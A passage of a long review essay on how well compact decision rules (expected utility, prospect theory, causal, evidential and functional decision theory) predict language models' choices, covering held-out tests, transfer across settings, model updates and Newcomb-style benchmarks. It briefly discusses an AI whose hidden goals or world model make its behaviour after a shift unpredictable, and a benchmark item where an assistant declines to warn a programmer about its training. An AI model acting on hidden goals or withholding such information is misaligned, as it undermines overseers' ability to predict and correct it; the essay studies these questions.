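| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 91% | 94% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% | 89% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 81% | 89% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 74% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 59% | 62% |

Overfitting should be slight because each fit uses at most four parameters and about 2,700 choices. Log loss should be only about 0.0015 higher on new choices of the same kind than on the fitted choices. A random split would probably have given nearly the same figures. The more important question is why prospect theory performs best.

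In three of the six conditions of a second experiment, about buying stocks, expected value reproduced 86.4% of the agent's choices and prospect theory reproduced 100%. Every stock could rise or fall with equal probability, and in 184 of the 1,350 choices the possible gain equalled the possible loss, so buying and not buying had the same expected value. Marks and Vollberg count these ties as predictions of buying under the expected-value rule, but the agent never bought in those cases. The 184 misses are 13.6% of the choices, which is the whole difference between the two rules. Prospect theory predicts these choices correctly with any loss-aversion parameter slightly above 1, but so would the rule "take the higher expected value, and don't gamble if they are equal", which has no parameters.

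None of the rules based on money fitted Llama 4 Maverick. The model took the gamble in 31.9% of choices where the gamble had the higher expected value and in 22.8% where the sure option did. The published log losses imply that it gambled about a quarter of the time overall, so always predicting the sure option would be right about 75% of the time. The best money-based rule was right 61.5% of the time, so its completeness is negative relative to that benchmark.

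The agent may still be predictable. The rules in this study have no constant term, so they cannot express a reluctance to gamble that is independent of the amounts. A rule with such a constant could match the 75%, and it might do better if other features of the prompt also affect the choice. By contrast, GPT-4o mini's log losses imply that it gambled in about 68% of choices, so prospect theory's 76% is only about eight points better than always predicting a gamble.

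Compact rules can also fit worse when the agent sees its earlier answers. Kimi K2.5's choices were 93% predictable in-sample when each gamble came in a separate prompt. When the prompt also contained its earlier ratings and choices, the figure for prospect theory fell to 76%. Fitting the parameters separately to each run improved the fit considerably, even after a penalty for the many extra parameters. Patterns of choice may therefore differ between runs of the same language model, depending on what is already in the conversation, in which case a single set of parameters describes none of the runs well.

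In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) fitted expected utility to a different kind of risk. They offered language models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a faulty one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far. Within each group, they predicted acceptance whenever the stated chance was above a threshold, which they chose to classify the most decisions correctly.

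These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions. However, the fit is in-sample and uses up to 17 thresholds per agent, one for each possible profit from −$8 to $8. It also uses a number that the agent wrote in the same reply, just before its decision. An agent that accepts nearly everything would be easy to classify in any case.

Barkan and colleagues then calculated a utility function u from the thresholds. At the threshold p, the agent should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so if w is its profit so far,

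p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

With a threshold of 60%, u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the utility of losing a dollar is −1.5. The equation makes each step in utility equal to the previous step multiplied by (1 − p) / p, which is positive for any threshold p between 0 and 1. The resulting utility functions therefore had to rise with profit, whatever the agents did. Barkan and colleagues mention this rise as a requirement for a rational agent, but the agents could have failed only by making decisions inconsistent with a threshold. A fair test of that consistency would apply thresholds from one set of contracts to another.

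*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* uses a stricter design to study how probabilities relate to decisions. For each case, it asks a language model for 16 separate outputs, including a probability, an answer on a rating scale, a plain decision and a bet with stated payoffs. It then scores predictions of a held-out output. To do well, a decision model has to connect answers to different questions, which is harder than matching a decision to a number in the same reply.

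### Which studies have an estimate of the ceiling?

| Study | Rule | What was new in the test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Toni | Attribute weights | Problems, many with familiar differences | Simple rules and a lookup table |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Utility ranking | Pairs of familiar outcomes | A minimum accuracy of 85% |
| Ge and colleagues | Prospect theory | Choices based on the same three pairs of gambles | Expected value and people's choices |
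| Abels and colleagues | Utilities and imperfect choice | Game scenarios | Restricted versions of the rule |
| Marks and Vollberg | Expected utility and prospect theory | Nothing | Other compact rules |
| Barkan and colleagues | Thresholds | Nothing | No rival rule |

Of the studies covered here, only Freedman and Toni's compares compact rules with a flexible predictor on held-out choices. Wang and colleagues compared many shapes of utility function on held-out choices, but all of them assume that the agent weights each outcome's utility by its probability. If that assumption is wrong, they will all fail in the same way.

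A flexible predictor needs a lot of data, but the agreement bound needs only a second reply to each test problem. Ge and colleagues already have ten replies to each prompt, so they could calculate the bound without querying the models again. Marks and Vollberg would have to collect new replies, because each simulated participant was given its own set of gambles only once. Repeating the same 90 gambles would show whether Llama 4 Maverick's choices are mostly noise or follow some rule that nobody has tried.

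## Does a rule fitted in one setting predict choices in another?

Freedman and Toni's rules predicted choices between new pairs of drugs, but the same program generated the old and new pairs, so this was prediction within one distribution of problems. Transfer comes later in the ordering of held-out tests because the test setting differs in kind from the one used for fitting. A customer relies on transfer when they see an agent avoid risk in made-up gambles and expect it to trade shares cautiously.

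The problems may differ between settings, for example because the sums are larger, or the agent may respond differently to the same problem, for example because its developer has retrained it. These two changes affect decision models differently.

### Fitting to one group of people and predicting another

The most careful measurements of transfer study people's choices and use machine learning only to predict them. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) gathered people's valuations of two-prize lotteries from 14 papers. The data cover 44 groups of participants, 30 of them from one study across 30 countries, with an average of about 2,750 valuations per group. They tested expected utility, several versions of prospect theory, and two flexible machine learning methods. These were a random forest and a kernel regression, which relies most on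 the lotteries closest to the one being predicted.

The researchers fitted each model to one group, froze it, and scored it on another group. They call the result the transfer error. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they also computed two ratios:

Normalised transfer error = transfer error / lowest error of any compared model fitted to the new group

Transfer deterioration = transfer error / error of the same model refitted to the new group

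Suppose prospect theory, fitted to group A, misses group B's valuations by $12. Refitted to group B, it misses by $10, and a random forest fitted to group B misses by $8. The normalised transfer error is 12/8 = 1.5 and the transfer deterioration is 12/10 = 1.2. Transfer deterioration measures how much a researcher would gain by collecting new data and refitting. It is a poor measure of accuracy, because a model that predicts equally badly in every group has a low deterioration.

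Liang notes that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models of choice under uncertainty. In ten-fold cross-validation within groups, both flexible predictors had lower errors than expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

The ranking reversed when models fitted to one group predicted choices in another. At the 95th percentile, the flexible predictors' transfer errors were roughly twice as large as the theories', and the gap was even larger for the two ratios. The random forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower. Tuning the flexible predictors by cross-validation within a group, which is standard practice, made them transfer worse than leaving them at their default settings.

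### Why did the ranking reverse?

Flexible predictors can learn local quirks, but that is not enough to explain why they sometimes transfer badly. In Andrews and colleagues' example of such a quirk, houses with numbers ending in 8 sell for more in neighbourhoods with many Chinese residents. Prospect theory is also quite flexible, and the flexible predictors did not always transfer badly. In the 30-country study, nearly all the groups valued the same 27 lotteries, and the theories and the flexible predictors had indistinguishable transfer errors. If people in another country value the same lottery differently, every model fitted elsewhere is wrong in much the same way.

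The theories gain their advantage when the lotteries change, as a small example shows. Suppose the only training data is a 50% chance of $10, which people value at $3. Expected utility with a power function fits this exactly when α is about 0.58. A decision tree also fits it exactly, by predicting $3 for everything. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both models are off by $1. Now suppose the new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.90, while the tree still predicts $3. (The paper reports a different curvature and a prediction of $10.80, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

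The theory does well here because it relates one lottery to another. It implies, for instance, that a lottery is worth an amount between its two prizes. The tree could learn this only from examples. If the theory related lotteries in the wrong way, it would extrapolate badly too.

Andrews and colleagues checked this explanation by trying to predict how much worse the random forest would transfer than prospect theory, using only facts about the lotteries, not people's answers. Their predictions had 70% less squared error than a constant guess. The most useful single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training data. When the models were trained on one of the three groups where it did not vary, the forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times in the remaining cases. Training on three groups at once also narrowed the gap between the two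 models.

For a language model, the choice of training problems matters at least as much as the number of replies. A researcher who collects a million replies about gambles for $100 has a very good flexible predictor for those gambles, but it may not predict choices about other sums. The researcher could easily add problems with other sums, but it is much harder to cover in advance everything an agent may encounter once it has access to a brokerage account.

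### From preference tests to games

Abels and colleagues tested transfer with language models as the agents. They gave each model 24 personas, such as one with strong concern for the environment, and fitted their rule to its choices in three games. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. In a collective-risk dilemma, a group must contribute enough to avoid a likely loss. In a common-pool resource dilemma, players draw on a stock that overuse can exhaust. The rule's utility function has the same terms for payoffs, inequality and the environment in every game, so weights fitted in one game can be used to predict choices in another.

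Models fitted in one game had some predictive value in the others. Preferences estimated from the study's 15 separate tests did not consistently predict play in the games, although the tests target the same concerns.

One reason may be that most such tests isolate a single concern, while in the games several concerns compete. An agent that gives to the environment when nothing else is at stake may still put its own payoff first when the two conflict. The games also require an agent to look ahead and guess what its partner will do, so a prediction can fail even if the agent's preferences stay the same. In either case, a good score on the preference tests is not enough to predict how the agent will share a resource.

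### High-ranked outcomes and the quality of writing

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested a setting much further from the original choices. They first found that utility rankings predicted 94.4% of seven language models' held-out choices. They then tested whether the same models would write better when promised, in return for good writing, an outcome they ranked highly.

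The models wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. For each comparison, a model wrote two texts on the same task. Both prompts described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Some outcomes were policies. Others were a number of lives saved among people of a given religion or nationality, or among animals of a given species. One prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other named one from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcomes, compared the texts in both orders and chose between them by majority vote.

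Across 8,400 such pairs, the text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). A small effect is therefore possible, but none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable one.

Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the judges could detect a change in quality. The table shows how often the text from the condition named first won.

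| Comparison | Essays | Abstracts | Reports | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Told to try harder or not | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

An instruction to try harder had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, whereas a high-ranked outcome made them less than two words longer. But we can't assume that the 76.8% figure is typical of such instructions. Ackerman explains in a post about the study, *do llms have desires*, that a forceful prompt had no effect on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, so the researchers looked for writing tasks on which it did. This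 doesn't weaken the main result, because they chose tasks on which quality can change.

Several further checks gave the same result. The advantage did not grow with the gap between the two outcomes' utilities. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The high-ranked outcomes also did no better than the ordinary prompt from the effort comparison. The instruction to try harder easily beat that prompt, so the models had room to improve.

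In a partial exception, the preferred outcome won more often at the largest utility gaps, but only when the outcomes were policies. Ackerman attributes this to worse writing for policies the models disliked, similar to the effect of harmful outcomes.

### Must a preference act as an incentive?

An obvious reply is that a ranking of outcomes makes no prediction about effort. To get one, a researcher has to add an assumption about how utility affects work. Economists would usually suppose that an agent picks the effort level e that maximises

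p(e) × u − c(e)

where p(e) is the chance of winning with that effort, u is how much better the promised outcome is than losing, and c(e) is the cost of the effort to the agent. If effort is costly, a larger u justifies more of it. If effort costs nothing, the best choice is full effort for every outcome that is better than losing, however slightly. A perfect utility maximiser could then write equally well to save ten lives or a thousand.

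This reply has some merit, because a language model may lose nothing by putting more effort into an essay. But then it should already be writing as well as it can, and the instruction to try harder produced better texts. The formula can't explain that improvement unless the instruction did something other than raise effort, such as indicating what kind of essay the judges would like.

A commenter on *do llms have desires* suggests a simpler explanation, that training models to write well regardless of what is at stake could remove any link between their preferences and the quality of their writing. The ranking would then describe how a model chooses between outcomes but not how well it writes, which would depend on the wording of the task. This explanation seems to fit the results best, though nobody has tested it by comparing models before and after such training.

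The models may also not have believed the competition was real. Ackerman replies that their writing changed when the same kind of prompt included harmful outcomes, and that they rarely expressed doubt in their written reasoning. The change in writing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained to avoid bioweapons might write a worse essay whenever the prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes a sponsor exists.

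Rankings may transfer better to tasks that are themselves choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This bears on Zhou and Ackerman's conclusion that preferences developers did not intend are not necessarily a safety concern. Some of the models valued people of certain nationalities far above others. This may never matter if such a model only writes essays, but deciding which country an aid organisation helps first is very close to the task in which the preference appeared.

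### What behaviour can reveal about choices after a shift

The question of whether the models believed in the competition illustrates a more general limit. Two agents can have the same preferences and behave identically in every recorded case, yet choose differently in a new setting because they have different beliefs about what causes what. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can still predict. Their basic result rests on three assumptions:

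- The agent behaves as if it had a world model, a description of causes and effects, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- The agent is "grounded", meaning that its world model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the original environment.
- The observer knows the agent's utility and has data on the results of every decision in that environment.

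The agent is weakly predictable after a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two options.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to help as many patients as possible. The table gives the recovery rates in the original environment.

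| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 40% | 1/2 | all |
| Not controlled | 60% | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Overall, 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B, so the AI chooses B. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that controls their blood pressure. The first row favours B, but it may not apply to all of these patients. Those whose blood pressure was already controlled may differ from the others in some hidden way, such as fitness, and the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment once the drug had controlled their blood pressure.

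The overall recovery rate with B would then be 40% if B helped none of those 60%, and 100% if it helped all of them. For A, the same reasoning gives a range of 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the AI could choose either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both match the table exactly. In one, 80% of patients on the second drug would recover with B and 20% with A. In the other, 40% would recover with B and 80% with A. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which of these it has learned.

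More data on patients with controlled blood pressure would help an observer predict the AI's choice. Suppose the recovery rates among these patients stay the same, but they make up a share q of the data. In the worst case for B, its recovery rate is q, while A's is q/2 + (1 − q). B is certain to be better if q is above two-thirds, and the observer could then predict the choice. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the ranges. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can never rule out any decision.

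The assumptions are strong, and relaxing them widens the ranges. In the original example, the AI might believe that B is up to 40 percentage points worse than A. If its beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, the figure rises to 55 points in one version of the calculation. If it pursues a goal of its own that is met in at least 90% of cases where the patient recovers, the figure is 64 points. If its goal may have nothing to do with recovery, past behaviour is no guide.

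These are worst cases over every world model that fits the data, including strange ones. Someone willing to assume that patients with controlled and uncontrolled blood pressure respond alike can predict B immediately, but may be wrong. Extrapolating with a decision model carries the same risk. Prospect theory could extrapolate to new lotteries because it assumed a relation between lotteries that the data from one group could not establish.

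How much the limit matters depends on the task. In a gamble with stated odds, the prompt gives the consequences of each option, and the main unknown is how the agent values them. When a shopping agent judges whether a cheap charger will break, or a trading agent judges how an interest rate rise will affect a share price, the agent has to predict the consequences itself, and a utility function fitted to gambles can't be used to work out what it will predict.

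### Agents trained to maximise expected utility

Nobody knows which rule most language models follow, if any, so when a fitted rule fails to predict choices in a new setting, the failure is hard to interpret. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* by training models to follow a known rule and then testing how well they followed it in other settings.

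Each case describes a person or situation, such as a student who has failed all of their first-year courses. The model must give the probability of some event, here that the student drops out, and choose whether to act or hold. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, expected utility recommends acting whenever the probability is above

cost of acting needlessly / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act) = 100 / 1,100 ≈ 9.1%

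Once the model has stated a probability, the rule predicts its choice with no parameters to fit. The researchers took 200 cases from 20 subject areas, combined them with five cost ratios, and described each problem in eight ways, including as buying insurance, placing a bet, and choosing between a sure and an uncertain payment. They trained each of six small models on its own probabilities and the actions that followed from them. Some versions learned to give only a short answer, while others learned to write out the calculation.

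Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' short answers contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Training reduced this error for every model, and the improvement carried over well to the five subject areas left out of training. The error rate there was within 3 percentage points of the rate in the areas used in training for five of the six models, and lower for the sixth.

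The models did worse when the payoffs were presented in new ways. When training had left out a whole class of descriptions, such as both betting and trading, the models that gave short answers still broke the rule in 16% to 43% of cases. Writing out the calculation helped a lot on familiar descriptions, where three of the models made errors in fewer than 2% of cases. But on an unfamiliar class, three of the six trained models did worse than they had before training, when they were only asked to reason step by step.

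The models' probabilities showed the opposite pattern. When the payoffs were described in a new way, the models that gave short answers stated almost the same probability as they had without any payoffs. The gap between the two probabilities was two to three times as large in a new subject area. These error rates use the probability from the same reply as the choice, so an observer who collected the probabilities in advance would make more mistakes in new subject areas than the rates suggest.

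Yamin and colleagues used the same five cost ratios in training and testing, so their results don't show whether the models would handle a new threshold, such as 30%. But even when they taught a model the rule directly, describing the same payoffs differently in the prompt made the rule's predictions much less accurate. A rule fitted to an untrained agent may also predict poorly when the prompt's wording changes.

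### When the developer updates the model

An update can change an agent's choices even when the problems stay the same. None of these studies fitted a rule to one version of a model and scored it on the next, but the training experiments give indirect evidence. Yamin and colleagues also trained versions to recognise when a problem left out one of the costs and decline to decide. Among these, the versions that wrote out the calculation broke the rule in 9% to 50% of cases where both costs were stated. Versions trained only on complete problems broke it in 2% to 18% of cases, although on a slightly different selection of problems. Training for the additional skill apparently made the original choices less predictable.

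Transfer deterioration, the ratio of a rule's error with its old parameters to its error after refitting, is a natural way to measure the effect of an update. Suppose a rule's squared error on a new version is 0.030 with the old parameters and 0.012 after refitting. The deterioration is 2.5, and the form of the rule still works but its parameters are out of date. If refitting lowers the error only to 0.028, the deterioration is just 1.07 even though the rule no longer works with either set of parameters, so it is important to look at the errors as well as the ratio.

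The 30-country data suggest that a compact rule will not necessarily predict an agent's choices after an update better than a flexible predictor does, because the update changes the responses but not the problems. However, a few hundred replies may be enough to refit a rule with two parameters, while a neural network trained on the old version's choices may need a large new dataset.

A researcher can also use past models to estimate how badly a rule may predict the next model's choices. With ten models, fitting the rule to each and scoring it on the other nine gives 90 transfer errors. Andrews and colleagues showed that if the next model is like a random draw from the same population, there is at least a 9/11 (82%) chance that a rule fitted to a randomly chosen one of the ten will predict its choices with an error no larger than the worst of the 90. The guaranteed chance falls to 9/14 (64%)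 if some kinds of model are up to twice or half as likely to come next as they were to appear among the ten. There is no guarantee if the developer has introduced a kind of training that none of the ten models had, and the only safe course is then to test the new model on the old problems.

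## Does accurate prediction show that the agent uses the rule?

Even a rule that predicts an agent's choices well in every setting tested may not be the rule the agent uses. Three claims need separate evidence:

- The rule predicts the agent's held-out choices.
- The agent is disposed to choose as the rule says, including in situations nobody has tested.
- The agent computes the rule, meaning that something inside it works out the quantities in the formula and the choice depends on them.

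Suppose an agent chooses between a sure sum s and a gamble that pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, and its choices fit the square-root utility perfectly. It takes the gamble whenever p√x is greater than √s. Squaring both sides gives p²x > s, so an agent that takes money at face value but squares the probability makes the same choices. This second rule is a form of dual theory, which Cueva compared with expected utility. However many of these problems the agent answers, its choices can't show which rule describes it better.

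A gamble with two prizes can distinguish a square-root utility from a rule that squares the probability of the larger prize. Suppose the prizes are 100 and 36, with equal chances. The square-root utility of the gamble is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so the gamble is worth the same as a sure 64. An agent that squares the probability counts 36 as certain and adds a quarter of the 64 difference between the prizes, so it values the gamble at 52. If the agent chooses the gamble over a sure 60, the square-root utility describes it better. Even then, the agent may not compute square roots. It could have memorised the values of many gambles and estimated the rest from those.

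### How similar scores hide different rules

Suppose a researcher tests two rules on 1,000 problems. They disagree on 50, and the agent follows the first rule on 45 of those. On the other 950 problems the rules make the same predictions, so they are right or wrong together. If both are right on 880 of these, the first rule scores 92.5% and the second 88.5%. In general,

difference in accuracy = share of problems on which the rules disagree × (share of those on which the agent follows the first rule − share on which it follows the second)

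Here the two rules differ in overall accuracy by 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. Completeness does not make the difference much clearer. With a ceiling of 94% and random guessing as the benchmark, the rules are 97% and 88% complete, and either figure could be reported as a good result. But on the 50 problems where they disagree, the first rule is right 90% of the time and the second 10%. An agent that flipped a coin on those problems would match the first rule 45 times or more in only about two of every billion tests.

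A small random test can fail to distinguish the rules. If they disagree on 5% of problems, there is a 36% chance that 20 randomly drawn problems include none of those. It is better to choose problems on which the rules disagree. When the agent chooses between a sure sum and a 50% chance of 100, expected value and square-root utility disagree only if the sure sum is between 25 and 50. If the sure sums are spread evenly from 0 to 100, three-quarters of the replies cannot distinguish the rules.

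Accuracy on problems chosen because two rules disagree is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary problems, so a researcher should report both. When such a problem has only two options, one of the rules must predict the agent's choice correctly. One rule can therefore score much higher than the other just because it resembles a third rule that the agent actually follows.

### Two decision theories and a pair of boxes

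Causal and evidential decision theory are an extreme case of rival rules that usually agree. Causal decision theory recommends the action that will cause the best results on average. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would lead an observer who learned of it to expect the best results. When a fair coin decides a gamble, taking the gamble is no evidence about how the coin will land, so the theories recommend the same choice, and even a million such gambles would not help to tell them apart.

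Evidential and causal decision theory give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses to introduce its tests of decision theory. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a very reliable predictor has forecast that the agent will take only box B, and nothing if it has forecast that the agent will take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then under evidential decision theory taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both, because the money is already in box B or not, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more.

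Under a third theory, functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in a predictor or a copy of the agent. The table shows why a researcher needs more than one kind of problem to tell the three theories apart.

| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble on a fair coin | Same advice | Same advice | Same advice |
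| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take box B | Take box B |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |

In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking does not cause cancer. For someone who enjoys smoking, choosing to smoke is evidence of having the gene but does no harm. The table gives evidential decision theory's simplest answer, which some defenders of the theory reject. They argue that a person who notices the urge to smoke already has this evidence, so the choice adds none.

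*Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* (2026) describes an informal test of seven language models. All seven took only box B, and the six that answered the smoking question chose to smoke. These answers rule out causal decision theory and the simplest evidential theory, and they fit functional decision theory. But the test used only a few prompts, and the problems are famous, so the models' training data probably includes many discussions of them.

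One variation put $1,001 in box B instead of the million, and two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes. The post treats switching as a sign that a model had not been reasoning from principle. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, evidential decision theory recommends the switch, because the expected value is about $991 for box B alone and about $1,010 for both boxes. DeepSeek assumed 99% and did this calculation. Grok 4 reached nearly the same figures and still took one box, so evidential decision theory fails to predict Grok's answer, not DeepSeek's. With a perfect predictor, the theory would recommend taking only box B. The question has to state the predictor's accuracy, because otherwise the answer could depend on the accuracy the model assumes.

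### A dataset of Newcomb-like questions

DTBench has many more such problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, it contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of the 537 questions, 407 ask what follows from a theory and have correct answers. The other 130 ask what the model itself would do or endorse.

Anthropic found that models that answered more of the factual questions correctly also agreed more often with evidential decision theory. But transcripts from Claude Mythos 5 suggested that it used a different rule. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that functional and evidential decision theory agreed, and it always chose the answer both theories recommended. In the other 12 it concluded that they disagreed,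 and it followed functional decision theory in 10.

Functional decision theory matches 100 of the 102 choices (98%), and evidential decision theory matches at most 92 (90%). The scores differ only because of the 12 choices on which the theories disagree. If those 12 choices were coin flips, at least 10 would match functional decision theory about 2% of the time, and the evidence is even weaker if several transcripts answer the same question. Anthropic also had no expert labels for what functional decision theory recommends, so the count relies on the model's own interpretation of the theory.

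One transcript shows how a model could make the choice a theory recommends without needing to apply the theory. In the question, a perfect predictor sends a letter asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the recipient will pay, or if there is a scandal, which costs $150 million, and the recipient will refuse. Paying is evidence that there is no scandal but does not prevent one, so evidential decision theory recommends paying and the other two theories recommend refusing. Mythos 5 worked through the theories and refused. But it also recognised the problem, named the paper it came from and noted the expected answer, so it might have given the same answer from memory.

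Some questions in the dataset measure something other than the intended disagreement. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer, and set aside 16 as confounded. One of these is about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that the program will train an agent to behave more like a causal decision theorist. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The scoring counts this as a causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily give it too. Cooper thinks that evidential and functional decision theory agree on 13 of the remaining 17 questions, so functional decision theory doesn't explain those answers either.

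### Testing for a threshold

Researchers can also vary one quantity and check whether the agent's choice changes where a theory predicts. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Causal decision theory recommends defecting at every score. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its replies, and less often at higher scores. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory predicts that decline.

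The evidential threshold, the similarity above which an evidential reasoner cooperates, depends on what the agent believes about the other player. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. If a similarity of X means that the other player makes the same choice with probability X, the expected payoff is X − (1 − X) for cooperating and 2(1 − X) for defecting, so cooperation is better above 75%. If a player who is not copying the agent always defects, the expected payoff for defecting is 0 and the threshold falls to 50%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the second more often. An agent that switches at 60% would therefore contradict evidential reasoning under the first assumption but fit it under the second.

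The models' behaviour also did not fit any simple threshold. Three cooperated even when told that the similarity score was unavailable, and some cooperated much less when the prompt described differences between the players instead of similarities.

Training can change which decision theory fits a model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. The training favoured defection because it compared each reply with others from the same batch. Afterwards, 24 of the model's answers to the DTBench attitude questions had moved from the evidential to the causal option, and two had moved the other way. This suggests a link between the model's choices in games and its answers to abstract questions. The link could be a shared way of reasoning, but a commenter suggests that models simply associate causal decision theory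 with defecting.

### The same choices with different weights

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) looked for problems that could test a theory of how people make everyday purchases. According to the theory, a shopper first puts a purchase into a category, which then determines how much each feature matters. For example, a shopper sees jam as a treat in an organic farm shop and cares more about quality, but sees it as a staple in a convenience store and cares more about price.

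The researchers ran about 140,000 trials on 12 language models. Each trial offered a standard and a premium version of a product. Most trials first gave a cue that suggested either pleasure, such as upgrading a product, or practicality, such as replacing one. Every model chose the premium version more often after a pleasure cue than after a practical one, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. People show the same pattern, so if the researchers had stopped there, they could have concluded that the theory describes language models too.

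A cue can raise premium sales without changing how much any feature matters. Suppose that after a practical cue, the log-odds of choosing the premium jam equal its quality advantage minus its extra price, in suitable units. With a quality advantage of 2 and an extra price of 3, the log-odds are −1, a 27% chance. A pleasure cue could add a fixed bonus of 1.5, or it could halve the weight on price. Both changes raise the log-odds to 0.5, or 62%, so choices at this price can't show which rule is better. Choices at an extra price of 5 can, because the bonus then predicts an 18% chance and the lower price weight predicts 38%.

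Sun and colleagues therefore varied prices and quality separately and estimated how strongly each affected the choice. They call these weights "attention", but they come from a regression on the choices, not from the models' attention mechanism. They analyzed the ten models for which they had suitable probabilities, with five kinds of cue each. Only 26% of the 50 combinations showed the human pattern of less weight on price and more on quality after a pleasure cue. If each weight were equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the other, 25% would show this pattern by chance.

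A fixed bonus doesn't fit the results either, because the cues had larger effects when a model was nearly undecided without them. The researchers suggest that the cues do help models categorise the purchase. They also tested a neutral shopping problem placed after eight others. The models chose the premium version 74% of the time when all eight had pleasure cues, and 49% when all eight had practical cues. Categorisation would explain this, but so would a simpler carry-over from the wording of the earlier problems.

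Sun and colleagues conclude that language models and people decide by different mechanisms. This conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, since no human volunteers answered the same questions. Sun and colleagues are more cautious about the similarities between models and people, which they say do not imply a shared mechanism.

### Recovery tests

Before interpreting a fitted rule, a researcher can use a recovery test to check whether the analysis finds the right rule when that rule is known. The researcher programs a simulated agent with one of the rival rules, has it answer the same problems as the real agent, and runs the whole analysis on its choices. Repeating this for every rule shows how often the analysis picks the rule that produced the data.

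In Cueva's test of this kind, which used simulated lottery valuations, cross-validation picked the correct theory at least 99% of the time when dual theory generated the valuations and 68% of the time when expected utility did. If the two theories are equally likely at the start, a result favouring expected utility has at least a 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.01), or about 99%, chance of being correct. A result favouring dual theory has only about a 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.32), or 76%, chance.

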